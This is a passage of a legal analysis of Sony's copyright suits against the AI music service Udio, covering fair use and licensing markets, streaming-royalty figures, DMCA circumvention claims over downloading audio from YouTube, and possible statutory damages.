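The Second Circuit faced this problem in *Texaco*, the 1994 case about scientists who photocopied journal articles. Publishers had set up the Copyright Clearance Center, which sold photocopying licenses that Texaco could have bought. The court said that lost fees count only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". It held that copying without paying is "less fair" when there is a ready way to pay. It thought this avoided the circularity as long as the ability to pay didn't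 decide the case by itself. One of the three judges dissented, partly because he thought the reasoning was still circular.

*Texaco* supports Sony's position, but the Second Circuit reached a different result in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). It ruled for a publisher that had printed small images of concert posters in a book about the Grateful Dead, even though the publisher had tried to license the posters and had paid for other images in the book. The court held that the use was transformative and that an owner can't claim lost fees from a transformative market. Sony quotes *Texaco* in its complaint but doesn't mention *Bill Graham*.

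Chhabria relied on *Bill Graham* and similar cases when he rejected the authors' claim to lost training fees in *Kadrey*. He said it made no difference whether a licensing market existed, because the authors weren't entitled to control it. Alsup reached the same conclusion in *Bartz*. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* criticizes him for treating the market as something that "could develop" when companies were already buying licenses, and for not explaining why authors had no right to it.

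The trial judge in *Ross* reached the opposite conclusion, holding that harm to a potential market for AI training data "is enough" (*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, quoted in Sag, 2025). Sag, a law professor whose work Meta cited in arguing against market dilution, generally criticizes the *Ross* ruling. But he concedes that its finding of market harm may be reasonable, because Ross set out to replace Westlaw.

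These rulings can be reconciled by looking at whether each court found the use transformative. Alsup and Chhabria found training transformative before they refused to count the fees, while the *Ross* judge, who counted them, found that it wasn't. In New York, *Texaco* and *Bill Graham* follow much the same pattern. The argument about fees may therefore help Sony little unless it also wins on transformative use, in which case the argument would strengthen a case that Sony was already winning.

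A 2018 decision, *Fox News v. TVEyes*, complicates this a little. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let customers search and watch clips. The Second Circuit found the service somewhat transformative, but still ruled against it because the company was taking revenue that belonged to Fox. Sony could use that decision if a judge found Udio's training only slightly transformative. Udio would point out that TVEyes gave its customers Fox's actual broadcasts. The Copyright Alliance cites both *Texaco* and *TVEyes* in its brief in the OpenAI case, where it argues that markets for training licenses are already "robust".

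Udio's deals are good evidence that a market exists but weak evidence that Udio needed permission, because companies often pay to end a lawsuit they think they might win. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court didn't hold it against 2 Live Crew that they had asked for permission to use the song and been refused, because they might have asked just to avoid being sued. The agreements also came after Udio trained its first models. *Texaco* allows for markets that are still developing, but Sony would need to show that a market for training licenses was at least likely when Udio copied the recordings.

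Sony bases a similar argument on Udio's terms of service, which since April 2024 have required users to let Udio train on any audio or lyrics they upload. Sony reasons that Udio therefore knew it needed a license for training. This isn't very convincing either, because the clause also covers storing and displaying the uploads, and a cautious company might ask for permission it doesn't need.

Licensing would have been more practical for Udio than for Meta. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on book licenses but gave up, partly because the right to license a book for training usually belongs to its author rather than its publisher. Sony controls the rights to the recordings in its catalog. Chhabria was also skeptical that having to pay would stop AI development. He wrote that if the works are as necessary as developers claim, the developers will find a way to pay for them.

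### What the numbers show

In its complaint, Sony relies on a report from May 2024, a month after Udio's launch, that Udio was making ten files a second, or 864,000 a day. If each was a 30-second clip, Udio was generating 7,200 hours of audio a day.

The number shows how fast Udio can generate files, but not how much they compete with Sony's recordings. Udio makes two files from each prompt, and a user may keep only one. Many files were probably experiments or jokes that nobody played twice. A file affects Sony's market mainly if people listen to it or use it instead of a Sony recording.

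Streaming services have better data. Deezer, a French service that uses software to detect AI-generated tracks, said in January 2026 that it received about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 39% of all new uploads. In November 2025, it had said that these tracks made up only about 0.5% of plays. It also said that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which generally means that someone used bots to play the tracks and collect royalties.

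Even a small share of plays going to AI tracks can cost labels money, because most streaming services pool their subscription revenue and divide it according to each owner's share of plays. Suppose the pool is $100 million and Sony's recordings get a quarter of the plays, so Sony earns $25 million. If AI tracks take 0.5% of plays and everyone else's share shrinks in proportion, Sony loses $125,000. At 3%, it loses $750,000. But if 85% of AI plays are fraudulent and the service catches them and refuses to pay for them, as Deezer says it does, the loss at 0.5% falls to about $19,000.

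Sony could lose streaming royalties even if fans played its recordings as often as before, because plays of AI music would shrink its share of the total. Sony quotes an April 2024 open letter in which more than 200 artists warned that AI music would "substantially dilute the royalty pools". It isn't clear that a court would call this substitution, though. Udio could argue that the loss comes from how streaming services split their revenue, since no listener has replaced a Sony recording with another track.

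Streaming fraud also existed before Udio. In September 2024, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Michael Smith with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. They said the scheme began years before Udio launched.

The best-known estimate of lost revenue comes from a study commissioned in 2024 by CISAC, an international body for the collecting societies that represent songwriters and other creators. The study predicted that music creators could have 24% of their revenue at risk by 2028, with a total loss of €10 billion over five years. It also predicted that AI music would account for about 20% of streaming services' revenue by 2028. Deezer's figures for listening are still far below that 20%. The study forecast how far AI music would replace human music and didn't measure sales already lost. It also concerns songwriters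 and composers rather than record labels.

Global revenue from recorded music rose 4.8% in 2024, the year Udio launched, according to IFPI, the record industry's international trade body. Udio will probably cite numbers like this to support its claim that Sony has no provable injury. They are some evidence for that claim, but the industry might have grown faster without AI music, and global revenue can rise even if revenue falls for the kinds of music most exposed to AI competition.

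None of these figures isolates Udio. Deezer detects music from several generators, including Suno, and doesn't publish a share for each. Udio has restricted downloads since it settled with Universal in October 2025, so the AI tracks that reached Deezer in 2026 probably came mostly from other services or were songs that users had saved from Udio earlier. Sony would still argue that people who listen on Udio's own site spend less time listening to Sony's recordings.

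The restrictions probably won't help Udio much with fair use, even if they limit future damage. Udio copied the recordings to build a service that let people download songs and use them commercially, and under *Campbell*, courts must consider what would happen if such conduct were "unrestricted and widespread". The restrictions could matter more to whether Sony needs a court order, because a judge would then consider what Udio is likely to do next.

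## Did Udio break a separate law by downloading from YouTube?

It may have. Sony argues that Udio broke section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans getting around the digital locks on copyrighted works, by downloading music from YouTube. Judges in New York and Boston have let record labels pursue this claim against Udio and Suno, but neither judge has decided whether YouTube has the kind of lock that section 1201 protects.

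Sony could win this claim even if a court excuses all of Udio's training as fair use. The law also sets separate damages for each act of "circumvention", which means getting around a lock. Sony wouldn't have to show that Udio trained a model on a particular recording, because the violation would occur as soon as Udio got around the lock.

### Access controls and copy controls

Section 1201 covers two kinds of protection. An access control keeps people from reaching a work unless they go through an approved process. A copy control stops people who can reach the work from copying it or otherwise infringing the copyright.

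| | Access control | Copy control |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around it | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Supplying tools for getting around it | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Sony accuses Udio of using a tool, not supplying one, so if YouTube's protection is only a copy control, Sony has no claim under section 1201, however Udio got past it. Congress left this gap on purpose, because someone who defeats a copy control and makes a copy can already be sued for the copy under ordinary copyright law, where fair use is a possible defense.

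The encryption on film DVDs is the standard example of an access control. Only players from licensed manufacturers have the keys, so nobody can watch the film without an approved player. Digital audio tape recorders, by contrast, had a copy control. They would copy an original recording but would not copy that copy, and both the original and the copy played normally.

Under the statute, a measure "effectively controls access" if, in its ordinary operation, it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment," with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. The measure doesn't have to be strong to qualify. Circumventing it means decrypting, bypassing or disabling it without that authority. The 2018 act extended the same ban to recordings made before 1972, so Sony can make this claim for both old and new recordings.

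The measure in dispute is YouTube's "rolling cipher". Sony Music Entertainment alleges that every YouTube video has two web addresses, one for the page that viewers see and a hidden one for the media file. YouTube encrypts the hidden address using a method it changes from time to time, which makes it harder for outside programs to download the file. Sony describes the cipher both as controlling access to the music and as preventing permanent downloads, so its description would fit either kind of control.

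### What Udio admits

In its April 2026 answer in the first lawsuit, Udio admitted taking training audio from YouTube, some of it with YT-DLP, but it didn't admit that using the program circumvented anything. It treated that as a legal conclusion it didn't have to answer, and said it lacked knowledge about how YouTube is designed. This is more plausible than it sounds, since people can use a downloading program without knowing how it works. But lack of knowledge may not help Udio much, because the ban on circumvention doesn't depend on whether the user understood the technical protection.

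The admission also doesn't establish how much of the music came from YouTube. Sony alleges that "many (if not all)" of the copyrighted recordings did, but Audible Magic's matches can't show this, so Sony would need something like download logs to connect the 30,117 recordings to the site.

Udio's admissions bind it in the first lawsuit. In the second, Sony can use them as evidence, but Udio could still try to explain them or limit what they cover.

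### Can a free video be locked?

Anyone with a web browser can watch most music videos on YouTube without paying or signing in. Udio argues that the cipher therefore doesn't control access and at most controls copying. In October 2025, Udio asked the court to dismiss the claim, calling it "a gambit to try to evade application of the fair use doctrine", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio admits to scraping YouTube audio for AI training*.

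Sony responds that permission to watch a video doesn't include permission to download it. YouTube's player fetches and plays the music, so ordinary viewers never handle the file. Sony compares this to a DVD, which the buyer may watch on a licensed player but may not decrypt with other software.

The comparison has some legal support in New York because of *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website owner who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. The owner argued that people who buy a DVD have the studio's authority to decrypt it. The court disagreed, because the studios had authorized buyers to watch the films but not to get around the encryption.

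Sony's distinction between a stream and a file is somewhat oversimplified, though, because a browser can't play a song without receiving the audio data. Viewers normally don't get a copy they can keep, and a measure that stops people from keeping copies sounds like a copy control.

Udio can also argue that Sony's reading would nearly erase the gap that Congress left. If making people use a service's own player is enough to count as an access control, almost any protection on a streaming service could qualify. Getting around a copy control online would then rarely be lawful, even though Congress did not ban it.

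Sony can reply that a measure that operates every time someone plays a work still differs from one that operates only when someone tries to copy it, like the one in the tape recorders. This distinction is sensible and fits the statutory definition, but it makes the answer depend on how YouTube's player works, which the labels' complaints don't explain.

### Judge Hellerstein's two orders

Hellerstein's (2026) *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* left the main question open. Udio had asked him to dismiss the YouTube claim before either side had presented evidence, so he had to assume the facts alleged in the complaint were true and draw reasonable inferences in the labels' favor.

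The labels argued that a single measure can be both an access control and a copy control, and that YouTube's cipher was both. Udio replied that the DVD cases didn't apply because YouTube's technology works differently. Hellerstein found that the complaint didn't describe YouTube's measures well enough for him to classify them or to tell whether the difference from DVDs mattered. He held that the labels had plausibly alleged circumvention and that a final answer "requires a greater factual record than the pleadings contain". Udio can make the same arguments again once that record exists.

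The order is therefore little guide to who will win. A vague complaint can be enough to survive a motion to dismiss, but Sony will need more than that to win. Whitford (2026), in *Sustained YouTube scraping claim in US a boost for creators; questions remain*, called the order encouraging for creators but noted that Sony still faced hurdles. One is that Google, which owns YouTube and knows exactly how the cipher works, isn't a party to either lawsuit, so Sony may need documents or testimony from it.

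Hellerstein ruled on the same issue again on May 21, in a proposed class action that independent musicians brought against Udio in 2025. The named plaintiffs are Anthony Justice, 5th Wheel Records and Heartland Publishing, according to their law firm, Hagens Berman. The plaintiffs accuse Udio of getting around protections on Spotify as well as YouTube.

Judge Hellerstein let the independent musicians' circumvention claim proceed, writing, "I see no reason to deviate from my reasoning in Sony", as quoted in MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026). The Spotify part of the claim may be easier to prove. Spotify normally requires an account, so Udio would find it harder to argue that the music there is open to everyone.

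He dismissed two of the musicians' other claims. In one, they alleged that Udio had infringed their copyrights by preparing derivative works, or new works based on existing ones, such as remixes or translations. MLex reports that he let them revise that claim. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), a short summary of the order, mentions the other claim, which was under the Tennessee Consumer Protection Act.

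The same musicians did a little better against Suno. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) reports that the court dismissed only the Tennessee claim and let the circumvention claim go ahead, along with a claim under the Copyright Act's section on derivative works. The two dismissals in New York don't affect Sony directly, because Sony makes neither of the dismissed claims.

### The fuller ruling in the Suno case

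The most detailed discussion of the YouTube question in a case about AI music came from Judge Saylor in Boston. Suno disclosed in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with YT-DLP and a similar program, and the labels then asked to add a circumvention claim. Suno argued that adding it would be pointless because the cipher was only a copy control. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, Saylor (2026) allowed the claim on August 18. On the same day, he refused to let the labels expand their list of recordings.

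Saylor thought a measure could control access even if viewing was free, because the statute defines access controls by the process people go through to reach a work, not by what they pay. He wrote that by Suno's reasoning, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a licensed player with every disc.

Suno relied on *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). Lexmark's printers checked electronically that a toner cartridge was genuine, and Lexmark claimed that this check controlled access to the printer's software. But anyone who bought a printer could read the software from the printer's memory without going through the check. The appeals court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

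Saylor held that this reasoning applies only if there is another way to reach the work that avoids the protection. Nobody had suggested a way to reach the recordings on YouTube except through its player. If the player has to go through the cipher, there is no unprotected way to reach them. He considered it reasonable to infer that the player does, but said both sides would need to develop the facts.

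He also left open whether the downloading programs circumvent the cipher. A person who uses an authorized process without permission hasn't necessarily bypassed it. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a New York court held that a company didn't circumvent a competitor's website protection by logging in with someone else's password, because it entered the password in the normal way, even though it had no right to use it. Saylor wrote that YT-DLP might similarly use a key that YouTube issues, might bypass the cipher altogether, or might do something in between.

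To prove that the cipher is an access control, the labels want to show that YouTube's player goes through it whenever someone watches a video. But if YouTube gives every visitor's browser what it needs to get through the cipher, Udio can argue that a downloading program merely uses the same process.

The labels' best response is *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), in which a company decrypted DVDs it had lawfully bought so that it could stream edited versions of the films. VidAngel argued that it had received the keys along with the discs. The Ninth Circuit held that only authorized players get keys, and that VidAngel had used other software. Sony can likewise argue that YouTube authorizes its own player to unlock the streams, and that Udio used YT-DLP instead. Udio would have to show that YouTube's arrangement is more like a shared password than a licensed player.

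Sony seems to have the stronger argument about free viewing, because *Corley* and *VidAngel* both involved people who were entitled to watch the films. It is much harder to predict what the evidence about YT-DLP will show.

### Other courts, and an appeal in New York

Other trial courts have also let claims about YouTube's protections go ahead. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, one YouTube creator sued another for using stream-ripping tools to take clips for reaction videos. In January 2026, Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi in California found that the rolling cipher qualified as an access control even though the videos were free to watch, according to Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA*. Her conclusion was firmer than Hellerstein's or Saylor's, but it came at the same early stage, in a decision on whether to dismiss the case.

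YouTube creators have sued several companies that train AI models to generate video. Judges refused to dismiss scraping claims against Snap in August (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026) and Apple in October (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026). A New York judge did the same for claims against Runway AI in early November (Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). News searches turned up no decision dismissing a rolling-cipher claim against an AI company.

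But courts don't treat every barrier to scraping as an access control. In December 2025, a New York judge dismissed a claim that OpenAI had circumvented a publisher's robots.txt files, which websites use to ask automated programs to stay away from certain pages. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) quotes the judge's explanation that such files are "merely requests", because a program can ignore them without taking any extra step. YouTube's cipher is different because a program has to deal with it to get the file.

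Sony also cites *UMG v. Kurbanov*, a 2021 case in Virginia against the operator of two stream-ripping sites. The labels won by default after the operator stopped taking part, so nobody tested their account of the technology.

The Second Circuit has yet to decide the case most likely to matter for Udio. In 2020, a stream-ripping service called Yout sued the labels' trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America, after the group got Google to remove links to Yout from search results. Yout asked a Connecticut court to declare its service lawful. Underhill (2022), in *Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, ruled for the trade group. He concluded that Yout had failed to show that it didn't circumvent YouTube's protections, according to Van der Sar (2025), in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*.

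On appeal, Yout and its supporters argued that the judge had confused access controls with copy controls. They also warned that his reasoning threatened many useful programs that work similarly, according to Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*. Udio and Suno also told the appeals court that the ruling was wrong, and Yout replied that their criticism was "precisely right", according to Complete Music Update's *Stream-ripper Yout says Suno and Udio have criticism "precisely right"* (2025).

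The Second Circuit still hadn't ruled in the spring of 2026, according to TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*, and later news reports mention no decision. Hellerstein declined to guess how the court would rule, but said Sony and Udio could raise the decision when it came.

Sony's claim could survive a loss for the labels in the *Yout* appeal, depending on the court's reasoning. Because Yout was the plaintiff, the Connecticut judge had to accept its description of YouTube, including its statement that the content wasn't encrypted. The Second Circuit could reverse him solely because he decided too much without evidence. Sony would then be roughly where Hellerstein left it, with the facts still to prove. But if the court held that a video anyone can watch for free has no access control, Sony's claim would fail in both lawsuits.

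### Why fair use might not excuse the download

Fair use is a defense to copyright infringement, but circumvention is a separate violation. Even if Udio's use of the recordings was fair, that would not excuse any circumvention used to download them from YouTube.

The Second Circuit took roughly this view in *Corley*. It read section 1201 as a ban on breaking digital protections, whatever people do with the material afterwards. The defendants argued that this would prevent fair use of films on DVD. The court answered that nobody has a right to make fair use copies by their preferred method, and that people could still film the screen with a camera.

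Sony Music cites a newer case for the same point, *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), which quotes *Corley*. *Green* supports the point less directly than Sony suggests. A computer security researcher was arguing that section 1201 violated the right to free speech, and the court wasn't deciding whether fair use could excuse a particular act of circumvention.

Congress allowed the Librarian of Congress to grant exemptions every three years where the ban interferes with lawful uses. The exemptions adopted in 2024 allow some text and data mining by university researchers, but none covers a company downloading music to train a commercial model. This process makes it harder for Udio to argue that courts should add a general fair use exception.

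Udio has two possible responses. The first relies on a sentence in Section 1201 providing that the section doesn't affect defenses to copyright infringement, "including fair use". Udio could argue that this sentence would mean little if labels could use the section to punish a fair use. The trial judge in the *Corley* litigation read the sentence more narrowly, as preserving fair use only as a defense to infringement, and that reading fits the wording better.

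The second possibility is more promising because appeals courts disagree about whether a circumvention claim needs some connection to copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit required one in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage door openers. The Ninth Circuit declined to in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. If the judge in New York found that Udio's copies were fair use and then followed *Chamberlain*, Sony would have trouble showing any infringement connected to the circumvention. *Corley* supports Sony, but it was decided before this disagreement arose.

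If the court finds that Udio broke section 1201, Sony could also argue more strongly in the fair use dispute that the YouTube downloads should be treated like Anthropic's pirated books.

### Was Sony injured?

Only a "person injured" by circumvention can sue over it. In its answer, Udio lists a lack of "statutory standing" among its defenses, meaning that the statute doesn't allow Sony to sue. The argument is that YouTube built the cipher and Udio allegedly got around YouTube's system, so any injury was YouTube's.

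This looks like one of Udio's weaker defenses. The statute lets "any person injured" sue, not just whoever built the lock, and it defines both access controls and circumvention in terms of the copyright owner's authority. Film studios sued in *Corley* even though electronics companies had developed the DVD encryption. If Udio were right, a label that released its music through streaming services would have to rely on those services to enforce this part of the law.

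Two rulings on Google's SearchGuard, a system that blocks automated scraping of search results, also suggest that owning the blocking technology isn't what matters. Google sued SerpApi, a company that collects and resells its results, and a judge dismissed the claims for now in July 2026. The judge found that Google hadn't plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the authority of the people who owned the copyrighted content in those results, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. Sony doesn't have that problem, because it owns or controls the recordings.

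Reddit also sued SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity for collecting Reddit posts from Google's results. In *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, Masnick (2026) objects that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi was scraping Google, not Reddit. But most of Reddit's claims survived, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). If Reddit can sue over Google's system without owning the system or the copyrights, Sony should be able to sue over YouTube's system.

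The Reddit decision also bears on some of the arguments about the cipher. The court treated SearchGuard as an access control even though anyone can see Google's results for free, which helps Sony. But it dismissed a separate claim that required a copy control, because SearchGuard was an access control. That reasoning is in tension with the labels' argument that one measure can be both. The court also did not decide whether a nexus to infringement is required, finding that Reddit had met any such requirement.

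ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made an argument like Udio's in August, when it said that YouTube creators suing it had no statutory standing to bring a circumvention claim (ByteDance, 2026). On October 2, a California judge refused to dismiss the case, finding that the creators had plausibly alleged that they were harmed and that ByteDance circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.

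Sony will still have to say what its injury was. The streaming income it lost from a single download would be tiny. A lost license fee would be larger, but if a court had ruled that the training was fair use, Udio could argue that Sony was never entitled to one. Sony's stronger argument is that it released the recordings only for streaming and lost control of permanent copies.

Copies that fans uploaded could be a bigger problem for Sony. Sony says it posts "certain of" its recordings on artists' official channels, where it can easily show that YouTube protects the music with Sony's authority. But Udio may have downloaded some of the same songs from other people's accounts, which posted them without Sony's permission. Labels often leave such uploads online and take a share of the advertising money, which might count as giving YouTube authority to protect them. If it doesn't, Sony may have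 to show which upload Udio took each recording from.

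## How much could Udio have to pay?

If Sony wins on all 30,117 recordings, Udio could owe between $6 million and $4.5 billion, not counting the YouTube claim. The range is wide because Sony is asking for statutory damages, which a copyright owner can collect for each infringed work without proving a loss.

Sony could instead ask for its actual losses plus Udio's profits, and it can wait until just before final judgment to choose. But statutory damages are the obvious choice, because Sony hasn't identified any lost sales and Udio may not have much profit to hand over.

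### The price per recording

Under the Copyright Act, statutory damages ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 per work. A court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful, or as little as $200 if it was innocent. Sony Music Entertainment is asking for up to $150,000 per work. In its August answer, Udio argued that any infringement was innocent and that damages should be "as low as $200 per work infringed", Music Business Worldwide reported.

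| Amount per work | When it applies | First lawsuit (333 recordings) | Second lawsuit (30,117 recordings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for innocent infringement | $66,600 | $6.0 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $249,750 | $22.6 million |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $10.0 million | $903.5 million |
| $150,000 | Maximum for willful infringement | $50.0 million | $4.52 billion |

The first lawsuit began with 1,670 recordings, according to the *Joint Statement re RFPs in Udio case* (2025), a filing about which documents the two sides had to hand over. The most Udio could have to pay in that lawsuit was then $250.5 million, which fell to about $50 million after Universal and Warner settled. The second lawsuit then raised Udio's total potential liability more than ninetyfold.

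The maximum could rise again. Sony Music told the court in May that it had enough evidence to sue over all of its works that appeared in the match results. Each additional 10,000 recordings would add $1.5 billion.

The law allows only one award per work, however many times the defendant copied it. Sony would therefore receive only one award for a recording that Udio allegedly copied at each step of training.

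The Supreme Court's decision in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998) lets either side insist that a jury set the amount. The Second Circuit's factors for setting it include the defendant's state of mind, what the defendant saved or earned, what the copyright owner lost, and the need to deter others. So Sony's thin evidence of lost sales could still lower the award.

Juries have sometimes awarded record labels very large sums. In 2019, a Virginia jury ordered the internet provider Cox to pay Sony and other labels $1 billion because its customers had pirated 10,017 works, or almost $100,000 per work. At that rate, Udio would owe about $3 billion. Higher courts later threw out the Cox award because of disputes over Cox's liability, not the amount.

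An award can also be so large that it violates the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In a 1919 case about a railroad that overcharged passengers, the Supreme Court set the test as whether the penalty is "wholly disproportioned to the offense". Anthropic pleaded a due process limit in its first lyrics case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic raises 20 affirmative defenses, including fair use, innocent infringement, copyright misuse* (2025). Udio left this defense out of its April list in the first lawsuit but reserved the right to add more. The defense is hard to win. In 2013, an appeals court upheld a $675,000 award against a student who had downloaded and shared 30 songs.

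### Willful or innocent?

In New York, infringement is willful if the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the owner's rights. Sony's most specific evidence of willfulness is the clause in Udio's terms of service that requires users to license their uploads for training.

The clause is better evidence of willfulness than of a licensing market, because even a company that was just being cautious must have noticed the risk. But Sony dates the terms to April 2024, the month Udio launched. By then, Udio had already collected the music and trained its first models on it, so the clause is weak evidence of what the founders believed while doing so.

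Sony also cites Udio's refusal to identify its training data, but this is weaker evidence because most companies facing a lawsuit would keep quiet. The letter that prompted the refusal may matter more, because in it the labels told Udio on April 25, 2024 to stop copying their recordings. Udio would have trouble claiming ignorance about any copies it made after that.

Udio's best answer is that it thought the copying was fair use. Even a mistaken belief can defeat willfulness if it was reasonable. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), the Sixth Circuit rejected a copy shop's fair use defense but held that its infringement wasn't willful, because the law was so unsettled. Two federal judges have since held that AI training is fair use, so it would be odd to call Udio reckless for believing the same. This argument helps less with the way Udio got the files. If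 a jury found that the infringement wasn't willful, the maximum would fall from $4.52 billion to $903.5 million.

Innocence is much harder to establish. Udio would have to prove that it didn't know it was infringing and had no reason to think so. A belief in fair use probably isn't enough. The same part of the act makes a special exception for library and school employees who reasonably believed their copying was fair use, and that exception would hardly be needed if the same belief excused everyone.

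Udio's plea of innocent infringement looks fairly routine. Suno, which shares a law firm with Udio, also asks for damages to be limited to $200 per work, according to Music Business Worldwide, and Anthropic has pleaded innocent infringement too.

Copyright notices also make it harder for Udio to use an innocence defense. A court must generally give that defense no weight if a proper notice appears on the published records the defendant had access to. For recordings, the notice is the symbol ℗ with the year and the owner's name. Sony says it puts the symbol and the owner's name in the description of each recording it uploads to artists' official YouTube channels.

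Udio can reply that the rule concerns "phonorecords", which are physical objects such as CDs, and that a YouTube description isn't one. Two appeals courts have applied the rule to people who downloaded songs from file-sharing networks, holding that notices on the CDs on sale were enough. One of the rulings, *Maverick v. Harper* (2010), raised what a woman owed for sharing 37 songs as a teenager from $200 to $750 per song. Justice Samuel Alito thought there was a strong argument against applying the rule to downloads, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The two rulings don't bind a New York judge, but a company that set out to collect the best recorded music available is in a worse position than a teenager to claim it didn't know who owned the music.

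### How many works would count?

The totals so far treat each recording as a separate work. But the Copyright Act counts all the parts of a compilation as one work for statutory damages, and an album is a compilation. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), two songwriters sued over the copying of two of their albums. The Second Circuit allowed one award per album rather than one per song, for a total of $2,400, because the songwriters had released the songs as albums.

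The result depends on how the owner released the music. In *EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016), the same court upheld separate awards for songs that the labels had also sold as individual tracks. Sony has probably released nearly everything on its list that way, since download stores and streaming services offer tracks individually. Its complaint alleges only that it has "commercially exploited" all the recordings, so Sony would still have to prove that each one was available separately when Udio copied it. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit allowed only one award per album even if the label also sells the tracks individually, but a trial judge in New York has to follow the Second Circuit.

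If the album rule applied to Sony's whole list, and we assume each album accounted for ten of the listed recordings, Sony would have about 3,012 works. The maximum would drop from $4.52 billion to about $452 million, and the ordinary minimum would be $2.3 million. With five recordings per album, both figures would double.

Registration dates could also shorten the list. An owner generally can't collect statutory damages for infringement that began before it registered the recording, unless it registered within three months of release. For recordings made before the 1972 cutoff, statutory damages are available only if the copying happened more than 90 days after the Copyright Office indexed the recording. Sony gives no registration dates in the text of its complaint.

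Udio has already challenged some of the registrations in the first lawsuit. Every thousand recordings that became ineligible for statutory damages would lower the maximum by $150 million. Sony could still claim actual damages for them, but it would have to prove those.

### What the YouTube claim would add

Getting around an access control carries its own statutory damages, from $200 to $2,500 for each act. If Udio did this once for every recording on the list, these damages would total between about $6 million and about $75 million.

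Nobody knows how a court would count the acts. If Udio downloaded three different uploads of each song, Sony could argue for three acts per recording and a maximum of $226 million. Udio could answer that running one program over a long list of videos was a single act, which would limit damages to $2,500. That count seems too low, since each file needed its own download.

In *UMG v. Kurbanov*, the Virginia stream-ripping case, the court awarded $1,250 in circumvention damages for each of 1,618 recordings, plus $50,000 each for infringement. At the same rates, Udio would owe about $38 million for circumvention and $1.5 billion for infringement. But the labels won that case by default, so no one argued for lower damages.

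A judge can reduce circumvention damages if the defendant shows it had no reason to know it was breaking this law. Udio says in its plea that it doesn't know how YouTube is designed. This might therefore reduce what Udio owes, even if it can't defeat the claim.

Sony's lawsuit doesn't include a claim that Udio removed copyright-management information, such as an owner's name, from recordings. Sony and Warner make that claim in their lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics, where they want up to $25,000 for each alleged removal, according to Fortune (2026). For 30,117 recordings, the claim could have added as much as $753 million. Sony may have left it out because it would have had to prove that Udio removed the information knowing this would help or hide infringement.

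### What Anthropic paid per book

The largest payment so far in a US case about AI and copyright is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers in *Bartz*. The settlement covered about 482,000 books, which comes to roughly $3,100 per book before lawyers' fees. At that rate, Sony's 30,117 recordings would cost Udio about $94 million, and the 333 recordings in the first lawsuit would cost about $1 million.

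The price was about four times the ordinary minimum and only 2% of the maximum for willful infringement. It is a better guide than $4.5 billion to what a company might pay to avoid a trial, but Udio's case differs in two ways. Judge Alsup had already held that training on the books was fair use, so Anthropic was paying for downloading and keeping pirated copies. Sony is also suing over the training, which should raise the price if that claim is strong. But Udio took music from a site where Sony itself posts recordings, and a jury might find that less offensive than using a pirate library.

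Anthropic could also afford the settlement. It had announced $13 billion in new funding the same month, and in theory it could have had to pay more than $70 billion. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) suggests that the settlement may encourage other AI developers to settle and buy licenses, since many of them may have used the same pirated collections.

### What Udio could afford

Udio's only publicly reported funding is $10 million. It announced the round, led by Andreessen Horowitz, at its launch in April 2024, according to *Generative AI Music Startup Udio Come Out of Stealth With $10M* (2024). Music Business Worldwide reported that the rappers will.i.am and Common and the music distributor UnitedMasters also invested. *How Much Did Udio Raise?*, a page from the business data vendor ZoomInfo, lists no later round. Udio may have raised more privately. In its April answer,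 it admitted only to raising "millions of dollars".

Udio's reported $10 million equals $332 for each recording on Sony's list. That would cover damages of $200 per recording but less than half of the total at $750, and Udio has presumably spent much of the money by now. Unless it has substantial unreported funds, losing could bankrupt it even at the ordinary minimum of $750 per recording. The difference between $900 million and $4.5 billion may therefore not matter much in practice, because Sony couldn't collect either amount.

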